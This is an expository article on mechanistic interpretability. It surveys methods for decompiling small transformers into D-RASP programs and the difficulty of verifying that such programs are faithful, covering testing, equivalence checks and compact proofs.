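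Huang and colleagues proved that this construction works for any GPT-2-style transformer that satisfies one assumption, described below. The D-RASP program has the same outputs as the transformer, and its matrices follow directly from the transformer's weights. The residual stream at every layer is a linear combination of the program's variables, so the program also matches the transformer internally.

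The assumption concerns layer norm, which subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its spread:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β

Here γ and β are learned and ε is a tiny constant. The variance depends on the whole vector, so the effect of one path depends on all the others. A contribution of 6 counts as 3 when the spread is 2, but as 1 when the spread is 6. The linear layer norm assumption is that a constant can replace the varying divisor with almost no change in the transformer's behavior:

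(x − mean) · γ′ + β

Each path is then always scaled by the same amount, and the constant γ′ can be merged into the neighboring matrices. The assumption was inspired by Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to satisfy it with little loss of performance. Huang and colleagues fit only the constants and don't change the transformer's weights, so the assumption has to hold for the network as trained.

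Even when it does, the exact program is often far too long. With four heads per layer, each variable becomes five, because it continues unchanged and also passes through every head. The method also splits each MLP into parts that read one variable each, which doubles the number. Over four layers, the count grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Selectors grow even faster, because each head needs one for every pair of variables. The fourth layer alone needs 4 × 2,000² = 16 million selectors, which make up nearly all of the program's 16,201,616 lines. The program for a one-layer network with four heads has only 56 lines.

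### Pruning and primitives

The method never writes out the full program. It prunes in three stages, from coarse to fine:

1. **Connections.** It removes unneeded connections between components, such as the link from one head's output to another head's query. Each removal eliminates every path that uses the connection. This stage also fits the constants that replace layer norm.
2. **Paths.** It separates the remaining connections into individual paths and prunes those. If splitting an MLP changes the outputs too much, it leaves the MLP whole.
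3. **Selectors.** It expands the attention scores into pairs of variables, as in the table above, and removes the pairs that don't matter.

Every removable item has a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability of keeping it. In the first two stages, a closed gate replaces the item's contribution with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. Training adjusts all the gates together to minimize

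difference from the transformer's outputs + λ × expected number of items kept

The difference is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A higher λ gives a shorter but usually less faithful program. Huang and colleagues try many values of λ and pick the shortest resulting program with a match accuracy of at least 0.9. Because the gates change together, the method might remove two components that cancel each other out, which one-at-a-time pruning would keep. It still can't guarantee finding the shortest program.

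Next, the method tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with primitives from a library. Matrix primitives include "same token", "previous position" and "every third position". MLP primitives include leaving the input unchanged and setting its largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. The method keeps a replacement only if the program still matches the transformer closely enough. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP operations, so a person has to interpret most operations from their numbers.

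### A program for copying

One of the transformers learned to copy a list in which no number occurs twice. It had two layers with one head each. In simplified notation, the extracted program is:

```
1. back   = select(pos, pos, previous position)
2. prev   = aggregate(back, token)
3. match  = select(token, prev, same token; markers: start)
4. found  = aggregate(match, token)
5. scores = project(found, same token; markers: ignored)
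6. extra  = project(fixed scores)
7. prediction = softmax(scores + extra)
```

In each `select`, the first variable belongs to the current position and the second to the position it may attend to. The part after a semicolon is a separate rule for markers. If the list is 1 3 4 2, with a start marker before it and a break marker after it, the transformer has to produce 1 3 4 2 and an end marker.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
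|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | break | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| `prev` | start | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | break | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| `found` | – | – | – | – | – | start and 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | break |
| Prediction | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | end |

- **Lines 1 and 2** attend to the previous position and store its token in `prev`.
- **Line 3** looks for a position whose previous token is the same as the current token. At position 6 the current token is 1, and position 2 has a 1 before it. At the break marker, the special rule looks for the start marker instead, to find the beginning of the list.
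- **Line 4** copies the token from the position found. For position 6, this is the 3 at position 2.
- **Line 5** gives that token a high score and ignores markers.
- **Line 6** adds a fixed score for each token, which favors the end marker. This matters only when line 5 has nothing to offer, as at position 9.
- **Line 7** adds the scores and makes the prediction.

The program works only because no number repeats. If the list were 1 3 1 4, line 3 would find two positions preceded by a 1, and the program could not determine whether 3 or 4 came next.

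This program's match accuracy was 0.94. (That figure seems too low, because the program and the transformer each copied at least 99% of sequences correctly and should therefore agree on at least 98%.)

Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. In the same notation, it has four lines and no selectors:

```
1. shares  = aggregate(token)
2. allowed = element_wise_op(shares)
3. scores  = project(allowed, same token)
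4. prediction = sigmoid(scores)
```

Line 1 computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers so far. There is always exactly one start marker, so its share is 1 divided by the length of the sequence so far. Weiss and colleagues' counting program does the same. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the current depth is (1/2 − 1/4) ÷ 1/4 = 1.

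Line 2 is an MLP that matched no primitive. Huang and colleagues examined its inputs and outputs and found that it allows an opening bracket below depth four, a closing bracket above depth zero, and the end of the sequence at depth zero. The last two lines turn its output into a yes or no for each possible next token.

### The experiments

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as copying and addition, and on 17 formal languages, for which the transformer had to predict every symbol allowed next. They trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on up to 150. For each task they tried 108 combinations of settings, including the number of layers and heads, and kept the transformer that worked best on longer inputs. For some tasks they also kept other architectures and earlier training snapshots.

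The method ran on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a program had to match the transformer well beyond the lengths it was trained on. The two matched on an input only if they made the same prediction at every scored position. In the table, a transformer is length-generalizing if it was correct on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens.

| | Length-generalizing | Decompiled | Not length-generalizing | Decompiled |
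|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, best transformer for each | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Algorithmic tasks, all transformers and snapshots | 13 | 13 | 18 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks without a length-generalizing transformer were parity, addition and copying sequences with repeated symbols. On the algorithmic tasks, decompilation worked for exactly the transformers that length-generalized, but the 18 failures are not all independent, since ten are snapshots from two training runs. One copying network couldn't be decompiled when its accuracy on the longest inputs was 81%, but could be later in the same run, when its accuracy reached 99%.

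Some translations became much shorter. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a sequence, the translations of 56 and 16,201,616 lines both shrank to the same three-line program. It computes each letter's share of the sequence so far, scores each letter in proportion to that share, and predicts the letter with the highest score.

However, some of the formal languages were very easy. Three of the nine successful programs use no attention. One is a single line that makes the same prediction at every position, and the other two look up the allowed next symbols from the current symbol.

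### Short programs and length generalization

The connection between decompilation and length generalization comes from a conjecture in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*. Leaving position information aside, one set of transformer weights defines a calculation for inputs of any length. If training on short inputs leads to a rule that is correct at every length, the transformer should handle longer inputs without further training. According to the conjecture, this is likely under three conditions:

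1. A single transformer can compute the correct next token for inputs of every length.
2. A simple program can express this computation in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

The Discrete Transformer's program for running totals shows why variety matters, since it fits only the ten-number inputs used in training.

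The conjecture could be explained simply if transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. But *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* presents the conjecture as a prediction about behavior and does not claim that the weights resemble a compiled program. The decompiled programs provide some of the missing evidence about the weights. For instance, the copying program uses the mechanism that theorists had already proposed for copying.

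Later theory links length generalization to C-RASP, a dialect that counts symbols and compares the counts. Huang and colleagues proved that D-RASP can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP when it has no `pos` variable, limits the values in its matrices and rounds its results. The language in their main experiments is therefore closely related to C-RASP, although many of the extracted programs use positions.

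### What a failed decompilation shows

Huang and colleagues attribute their failures on networks that don't length-generalize to the networks rather than to the method. They suggest that such networks rely on tangled heuristics for which no short program exists. This must be partly right, since a network that gives wrong answers on long inputs can't be following a program that is correct at every length.

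But the network could still be following a short program that is wrong on long inputs, like the one for running totals. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six transformers that were at least 99.4% accurate on training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. They reran the method's first stage using only inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three now passed, while the match accuracy of the other three stayed near zero.

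For three of these six networks, then, the original attempt failed because one program had to cover both their orderly behavior on short inputs and their erratic behavior on long ones. A program for short inputs wouldn't explain the errors on long ones, but it would still be useful to someone who runs the network only on short inputs. The other three seem hard to describe even where they work well, at least in D-RASP.

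All the failures in the main experiments occurred in the first stage, because no version with constant layer norm reached a match accuracy of 0.9. This shows that layer norm matters to these networks, but they could still have short programs. The method failed on the following formal languages.

| Allowed strings | Transformer's accuracy at 101–150 tokens |
|---|---|
| No three 0s in a row | 100% |
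| Brackets nested up to three deep | 100% |
| Repetitions of aaaa | 100% |
| Repetitions of abab | 100% |
| A 0 followed only by 2s at the end | 100% |
| No odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 88.3% |
| Even length and an even number of 1s | 21.6% |
| Numbers of 0s and 1s that differ by a multiple of 3 | 2.3% |

The second row most clearly shows that the method can fail even when a short program for the task exists. The method succeeded on brackets nested two, four and twelve deep, but failed at depth three. Changing the limit in the second line of the depth-four program would make it solve the depth-three task. The transformer that the method failed to decompile had one layer, one head and 16 dimensions, and it made no errors in testing. It may use layer norm in its calculation, and if so, a short program might describe it in a language with a layer norm operation.

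Theory did predict one of the five decompilation failures in which the transformer had 100% accuracy, because C-RASP cannot express the language in which the string must end with a 0 followed only by 2s. Huang and colleagues suspect that the transformer scored so well only because they did not design a hard test for it. The prediction does not explain the failure at depth three.

To check whether layer norm was the only obstacle, Huang and colleagues pruned the failed networks again with the original layer norm in place. Most of them still needed a large share of their connections to reach a match accuracy of 0.9. This is better evidence than the original failures that the networks' internals are complicated, but it shows only that one pruning method didn't find a small set of connections that reached that accuracy.

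Missing primitives make the program harder to read, but it still counts as a success. If nothing in the library fits an MLP, the method keeps the MLP in the program, as in the second line of the bracket program. If nothing fits a matrix, the method pushes the original matrix's entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers. A missing operation in the language itself, such as division by a varying spread, can prevent decompilation altogether.

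At the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Huang and colleagues said the method applies only to length-generalizing transformers that implement RASP algorithms and whose layer norm can be linearized. That is the safer interpretation, since a failure alone doesn't show which condition was missing. Running the method on networks that follow a known short program but also depend on layer norm would be a useful check. If it fails on them, its failures on other networks should be treated as weaker evidence that those networks lack a short program.

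### Fidelity, coverage and program length

Huang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.9 by common sense. It is stricter than 90% agreement on individual tokens, but it allows a program to differ from its transformer on up to one sequence in ten. The decompiled transformers averaged 93% match accuracy after the first stage and 95% at the end.

Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting point, to see how often the method works on new networks.

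| Task | Match accuracy of published programs | Length-generalizing, out of 10 | Decompiled, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most frequent letter | 0.99, 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| Find the more frequent of two bits | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| Do this for three interleaved sequences | 0.80, 0.97 | 0 | 2 |
| Count from one number to another | 0.92, 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort numbers | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Copy without repeated tokens | 0.94 | 7 | 7 |
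| Copy without repeated pairs | 0.91, 0.99 | 10 | 7 |
| Reverse without repeated tokens | 0.95, 0.98 | 8 | 9 |

Replacing operations with primitives lowered the match accuracy of two published programs to 0.80 and 0.86, below the threshold. They still counted as successes because they had passed before that step.

The method decompiled 56 of the 80 new transformers. The number that length-generalized was also 56, but each group includes at least three transformers that the other does not. The correlation is still strong, though weaker than in the main experiments, where the separation was perfect. Some of the exceptions could be transformers just above or below one of the two 90% thresholds.

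Success on all eight tasks overstates how many transformers the method can decompile, because the main experiments used the best transformer from a large search. Only one of ten new transformers for counting could be decompiled. The method meets part of Craven's standard because, unlike the methods in the previous section, it needs no special architecture or training. But it doesn't work on every ordinary transformer, even among small ones that perform their task perfectly. It succeeded on three of the seven Tomita languages, whereas Merrill and Tsilivis extracted faithful automata from recurrent networks for all seven. Part of this difference comes from the networks, since three of the seven transformers did not generalize to longer strings.

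Huang, Bakalova and colleagues note in *Decompiling Transformers* that their programs, unlike most circuits, are not tied to particular prompt templates or input lengths. A circuit for copying would need separate connections to every position where the next token might be, while the copying program covers them all with one `select` operation. However, the researchers fitted and tested the programs on the same range of lengths, so the programs did not have to generalize to longer inputs, as the transformers did from 50 tokens to 150.

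The published programs are between one and about 20 lines long. Different training runs often produced the same program, even when different heads did the calculation. The ten transformers that found the most frequent letter had seven different patterns of connections after pruning, but all ten produced the same program.

Line counts can hide large differences in complexity, though. The sorting program has five lines, but one contains a matrix with over 22,000 entries and another contains an MLP. For copying sequences without repeated pairs, Huang and colleagues decompiled both a finished transformer and an earlier snapshot from its training. Both networks were at least 99% accurate and both programs have nine lines, but further training had made the calculation more complicated. The snapshot compares the current token and the previous one separately, then adds the two scores. The finished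 transformer combines three tokens in its MLP, and its program represents the result with a variable that has more than 4,000 dimensions.

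## Agreement on tested inputs and disagreement elsewhere

A program's measured fidelity to a network depends on what counts as a match and which inputs the test uses. Changing either can shift the measurement considerably, even if the program and the network stay the same.

### The scoring unit

If a program agrees with a transformer at 99% of positions in sequences of 100 tokens, there is one mismatch per sequence on average, but the share of sequences that match throughout depends on how the mismatches are distributed among the sequences.

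| Distribution of mismatches | Sequences that match throughout |
|---|---|
| One in every sequence | 0% |
| Independent of each other | 37% |
| All in the same 1% of sequences | 99% |

The middle figure is 0.99¹⁰⁰. If mismatches are independent, a program would need about 99.9% agreement per token to match 90% of the sequences in full. The match accuracy that Huang and colleagues use for D-RASP requires agreement at every scored position, so it is stricter than per-token agreement. A score based only on the highest-rated option, such as the chosen move in a game, is more lenient because it doesn't measure how close the other options came.

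### Tests that find no mismatch

If a test finds no mismatch at all, it still allows for some. With a true mismatch rate of p, the chance that n independent samples all match is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Goworek and colleagues' decompiled Breakout programs matched their network in all 49,189 game states tested. If those states were independent samples, the upper bound on the mismatch rate would be about 0.006%, or one in 16,000 states.

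But game states are not independent, because each board follows from the one before and differs from it only slightly. A program that misjudges an unusual bounce might be wrong many times in one game and never in the next. If the states came from 100 games, say, and mismatches occurred only in certain games, the test would have 100 independent samples rather than 49,189. The bound would then be about 3%. (For Astra's Breakout network, the on-off units in its weights are better evidence than any sample.)

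The bound also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Suppose a network behaves differently when it sees a keyword that occurs in one input in a million. A test with 49,189 independent samples would have a 95% chance of missing it. A different group of users might type the keyword every day, and an attacker who knows it can use it at will. The bound of 0.006% would not apply to their inputs.

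### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Before choosing test inputs, researchers have to decide whether the description should match the network's outputs (fidelity) or the correct answers (accuracy). Zhou noticed this problem in an extraction algorithm that he and his colleagues had published a year earlier. One configuration produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, another produced rules with high accuracy and moderate fidelity, and the 1995 survey criteria provided no basis for choosing between them.

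Extracted rules can't have both perfect fidelity (agreement with the network) and perfect accuracy unless the network makes no mistakes, because they must either copy each mistake or disagree with the network. If the network is right 90% of the time, rules with perfect fidelity are also 90% accurate, and rules with perfect accuracy have 90% fidelity.

Zhou proposed judging extracted rules by accuracy when the goal is a readable classifier and by fidelity when the goal is to understand the network. He also thought the emphasis on fidelity had misled researchers who only wanted accurate rules, some of whom advertised 100% fidelity.

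Later authors have mostly accepted the distinction but not the idea that one number is enough. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) observe that earlier work on extracting rules from large groups of decision trees compared methods by accuracy and neglected fidelity, which they consider necessary if the rules are also meant to explain the original model. Following other researchers, they recommend judging a method by the whole trade-off between fidelity and interpretability instead of a single point on it. They also separate external fidelity, which is agreement between predictions, from internal fidelity, which concerns how the model reaches them. Zhou's definition covers only external fidelity.

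A program that corrects a transformer's mistakes may help find them, since each disagreement between the two is a possible error, but it can't explain why the transformer makes them. Explaining them requires a program with high fidelity, and Zhou defines fidelity on a test set X but doesn't specify what X should contain.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, simplified one part of each, and compared the simplified version with the original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Extraction methods often make similar simplifications along the way, though a simplified transformer is not yet a program.

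The main task was to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The training data contained 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. After training, they appeared to compute the nesting depth in the first layer and use it in the second to find the matching bracket.

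Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They kept only the directions in which the head's queries and keys varied most. (Queries and keys are the vectors that determine the attention scores.)
- **Clusters.** They replaced each query and key with the center of its cluster. They point out that this continues the long tradition of extracting automata from recurrent networks.
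- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the position with the highest score.

They fitted the directions and clusters to 1,000 training sequences, while one-hot attention needs no data. The table compares the original models with two of the simplifications.

| Test sequences | Accuracy of original | Four dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns, different bracket types | 100% | Same prediction in nearly 100% of cases | Faithful |
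| New bracket patterns | Nearly 100% | Often a different prediction | Faithful |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Often a different prediction | Less faithful, slightly more accurate |

On new patterns, the four-dimensional version did worse than the original, which still worked almost perfectly. Someone who tested the smaller version only on familiar patterns would have missed this and concluded that four of the head's 32 dimensions explained its behavior. The clusters failed in the same way.

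The strongest directions captured whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which helps locate a bracket's partner because the number of positions between them is always even. This was mostly enough on familiar patterns, but on unfamiliar ones the simplified head often chose a position that was wrong by a multiple of two. These errors suggest that it failed because it lacked the weaker directions, which the original used to distinguish exact depths.

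One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction. On deeply nested sequences, the original model sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but spread too much attention over others. One-hot attention removed this error, which made the model more accurate but less faithful to the original, as in Zhou's dilemma. RASP's yes-or-no selections idealize attention in a similar way, so a program in the original RASP could overestimate how well a transformer handles difficult inputs. D-RASP avoids this problem by keeping the softmax weights.

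### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger transformers, which had four layers of four heads and predicted the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and tested each simplified model on Java and on three languages it was not trained on (JavaScript, PHP and Go). They counted only characters that the original model had predicted correctly.

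The simplified models agreed with the original more often on Java than on the other languages. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on those words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, which a model can often predict from the characters just before them.

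Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, unlike in the bracket task. Friedman and colleagues suggest that real code contains other clues to the right bracket, so damage to one head matters less. Unfamiliar inputs therefore don't always expose a bad simplification. The results also depend on which predictions are counted. Agreement was lower overall on characters the original model got wrong, but the difference between Java and the other languages was generally smaller.

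### Later evidence

Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the simplification to more varied data would help in some cases, but a simplification may also drop an important feature because the network represents it weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a small feedforward network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only the two strongest directions of its internal representation, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard feature better than chance. The two studies share an author, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

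Researchers often interpret a replacement network instead of the large language model itself. The replacement imitates one part of the model but has only a few features active at a time, each with a readable label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined such replacements for five families of open-weight models. They paraphrased sentences and checked whether the 20 most active features stayed the same. After they changed one word to a synonym, an average of roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 remained, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. After a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 5 to 14 remained. In their opening example, the features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen changed to ones about workplace culture.

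When a paraphrase changes the replacement's features, this is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because the model may also process the paraphrase differently. A faithful replacement should change its features when the model changes its computation. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff therefore also directly measured the distance between the replacement's output and the model's, which grew in later layers.

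*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* tested whether the outputs of circuits in image classifiers stayed close to the full network's, both on the input images and under every small change to them. Circuits found by testing sample images passed in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the data set. A circuit can therefore match the network on the tested images and differ from it on images very close to them.

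### A mechanism that predicted failures

Extracted mechanisms can also succeed on inputs where the network fails. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add one to a binary number (1011 becomes 1100). The usual method is to start from the right, change each 1 to 0 until reaching a 0, and change that 0 to 1.

The transformer wrote its answer from left to right and had learned a shortcut. According to the reconstruction, it did the following:

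1. Find the last 0 in the input.
2. Copy everything before it.
3. Write a 1.
4. Write 0s until the answer is long enough.

For 1011, the shortcut copies the first 1, writes another 1 and adds two 0s. But a number such as 111 has no 0 to find, and its successor, 1000, has an extra digit. The shortcut should therefore fail on numbers made up entirely of 1s, and the transformer did fail on all of them. In 91% of its failures, the answer was one 0 too short, such as 100 instead of 1000.

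Zhang and colleagues derived the shortcut from causal interventions, which change something inside a network and observe the effect. When they corrupted digits the transformer had already written, it could still complete the answer correctly. When they changed the position information of the digit before the final run, it began writing a 1 followed by 0s at the next step. The transformer evidently relied more on position than on the digits themselves. It is unclear how far the 91% was a true prediction, since the paper does not describe a forecast made before the researchers had seen any failures. But the mechanism does account for most of the errors, which a correct program for addition could not do.

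The example also shows how strongly fidelity depends on the test set. Suppose a transformer fails only on numbers made up entirely of 1s, and someone proposes the ordinary addition program as a description of it. Only one of the 65,536 binary numbers with exactly 17 digits is all 1s, so the program's fidelity on uniformly sampled 17-digit numbers is over 99.998%. A test with 49,189 random samples would have a 47% chance of finding no mismatch. If the test instead gives equal weight to each of the 17 possible numbers of 1s at the end, fidelity falls to 94%.

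### Four ways to look beyond a test set

Random testing could not distinguish these programs reliably, but other methods might. They differ in what a favorable result proves.

| Method | What a favorable result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample search | The search found no disagreement | Disagreements outside the search |
| Causal interventions | The network responds as the mechanism predicts | Changes that nobody tried |
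| Equivalence check | Program and reference agree on every input covered | Nothing within the assumptions of the check, but it may give no answer |
| Proof of performance | Average performance is at least a certain value | The location of the remaining errors |

Counterexample search is the easiest check to add to an existing method. The search that Weiss and colleagues built around L* found the email network's errors within seconds, while random sampling missed them. A counterexample proves that the extracted program and the network disagree on that input, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that they agree everywhere.

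Interventions test the proposed mechanism as well as the outputs, but their results can depend on the values a researcher inserts. Circuit researchers often replace activations outside the circuit with zeros or averages, then check whether the circuit still works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* found that circuits chosen this way remained faithful across a continuous range of replacement values in only 33% to 63% of cases.

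### Equivalence checks for binary code

The same problem arises with neural decompilers, which are language models that turn machine code into readable C. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) gives an example. The original function splits a number into two factors that are as close together as possible, but the decompiled version omits the check that the factors multiply to the right number. Both versions return 4 and 3 for 12, but for 5 the original returns 5 and 1 while the decompiled version returns 2 and 2. A test that used only 4, 6, 9, 12 and 20 would miss the error.

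Shypula and colleagues' system generates many candidate programs and picks the one whose compiled form best resembles the original binary. On one benchmark, it produced functionally correct code for 83.9% of functions, but they still had to judge correctness by running test cases.

Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2026), in *Faultless*, check equivalence without test cases. Their tool compares the language model's code with the output of a conventional decompiler, which is harder to read but more reliable. The check has two main steps:

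1. **Run both functions on symbols.** The tool doesn't choose particular numbers for the inputs. It records each result as a formula, together with any changes to memory and calls to other functions.
2. **Compare the results.** A solver for logical formulas determines whether any input could make them differ.

The answer is either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent". The second is necessary because no algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs. The main obstacle is loops, which may run any number of times. The tool matches each loop in one function with a loop in the other and tries to prove that corresponding passes have the same effect. This works when both functions implement the same algorithm in a similar form, but the check may fail for equivalent functions whose loops are arranged differently. Dramko and colleagues also loosen their definition of equivalence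 slightly to allow for some predictable errors of conventional decompilers. On a set of realistic functions, 90.1% of checks took less than a second.

This approach would be harder to apply to a transformer, because its matrices of learned numbers don't resemble the readable program the way a conventional decompiler's structured reference does. The exact D-RASP program could serve as a reference where it exists, but it may have millions of lines. Equivalence is decidable for a fixed vocabulary and maximum length, because one could try every input, but in practice there would be far too many. Wurm's results suggest that no efficient method works for all networks.

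Exact equivalence is also too strict for most decompiled transformers. A program with a match accuracy of 95% is already known to differ from its transformer, so a checker that reported only that the two are not equivalent would add nothing. It would be more useful to prove a limit on how much they can differ.

### Bounds on the difference

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves such bounds by joining a network and its circuit into one larger network and running an existing verification tool on the difference between their outputs. In tests on small image classifiers, all the circuits it certified remained faithful throughout the chosen neighborhoods, and they were only slightly larger than those found by sampling. But finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a third of a second for sampling.

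Ladner and Althoff apply a similar method to single layers of language models. They trained a replacement for one layer of GPT-2 with verification in mind, which reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would survive the paraphrases. Other certificates cover the attention pattern. For example, the method in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) can certify that the most attended positions stay the same within a range of small changes to the input.

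Combining such results across layers is difficult. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces a transformer's blocks one by one and calculates a limit on the whole model's error from each block's error and the most that later blocks can amplify it. Suppose each of 12 blocks has an error of at most 0.01. If no block amplifies earlier errors, the total error is at most 0.12. If each block can double them, the limit is about 41, which would usually be too high to be useful, even though the actual error may be tiny.

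### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a network to prove how well the network performs. A good explanation should allow a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the network's real accuracy.

A set of 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, was trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, they were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention by about 3.4, so for the input 10, 10, 10, 11, the 11 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 10s combined.

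The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs use the explanation to cover many inputs at once and assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Separate the network into three paths and group similar inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
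| Use more of the explanation and larger groups | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without a better method for adding worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs only 16 times fewer operations than the second, and its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The network is just as accurate in the last row, but the proof guarantees less than its actual accuracy.

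For example, suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately has to allow for −10, because it uses y = 0 for the part that adds and y = 10 for the part that subtracts. The better method in the third row separates out some of what the two parts share before taking worst cases.

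More faithful explanations led to better bounds in these experiments. When a proof treated the attention scores as depending on a single pattern, its bound was higher in networks where that pattern was more dominant. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a test that favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. The remaining small irregularities are the main difficulty. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error of the matrices' product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

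These proofs concern accuracy, whereas a decompiler needs fidelity. The method could probably be adapted by treating the extracted program's output as the correct answer, since it works with any measure of performance, but the result would still be an average. A proof of 95.3% fidelity allows mismatches on up to 4.7% of inputs without identifying which ones, so it could not rule out a rare trigger.

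Gross and colleagues also had to work out their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a network that represents several layers of a model with one shared set of features. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative for individual MLP layers, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model's performance.

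### Old tools and practical limits

Some of these remedies had early forms in the 1990s. Craven and Shavlik queried networks on new inputs, and Thrun used validity intervals to prove rules for entire regions of inputs. The L* algorithm dates from 1987, but Weiss and colleagues did not publish their method for applying it to recurrent networks until 2017. M-of-N extraction removed weights to simplify a network, but not to test a proposed mechanism. Thrun also had nothing like today's verification tools for image classifiers, or proofs that measure how much an explanation contributes.

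Counterexample search and interventions require little more than running and modifying a network, so they can be used on large models, but a search can cover only a small part of the possible inputs. Guarantees are still limited to small networks, single layers or narrow ranges of input. For a program decompiled from a full language model, the best available evidence would therefore be high fidelity on varied samples, successful interventions and a thorough search that found few disagreements, though all of these could miss a disagreement that only a rare input triggers.

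## Whether a matching program explains the network

Even a program that matched a transformer's outputs on every possible input might not explain the transformer. The program could compute those outputs by different steps, or it could be too hard to read.

### Same outputs, different steps

The XOR function outputs 1 when exactly one of two Boolean inputs is 1. Here are two programs for it:

```
Program A                       Program B
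either = a or b                 only_a = a and not b
both   = a and b                only_b = b and not a
output = either and not both    output = only_a or only_b
```

| a | b | `either` | `both` | `only_a` | `only_b` | Output of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both programs have perfect fidelity to any network that computes XOR, but the hidden units may match only one of them. For example, Program B describes a network that computes ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), because the network's two hidden units are exactly `only_a` and `only_b`. Program A does not describe this network. Both units are 0 for the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1, so nothing in the hidden layer corresponds to `both`.

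Another network computes ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1). Its first unit is above zero whenever `either` is true, and its second equals `both`. The hidden layer has the same values for inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it does not represent `only_a` or `only_b`. For this network, Program A is the right description.

### Consistency across training runs

The consistency criterion of the 1990s can't distinguish these programs either. It requires only that rules from different training sessions classify unseen cases alike, which Programs A and B do. Huang and colleagues made a stricter test possible by comparing the extracted programs themselves across ten training runs per task.

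| Task | Transformers decompiled | Different patterns of connections | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
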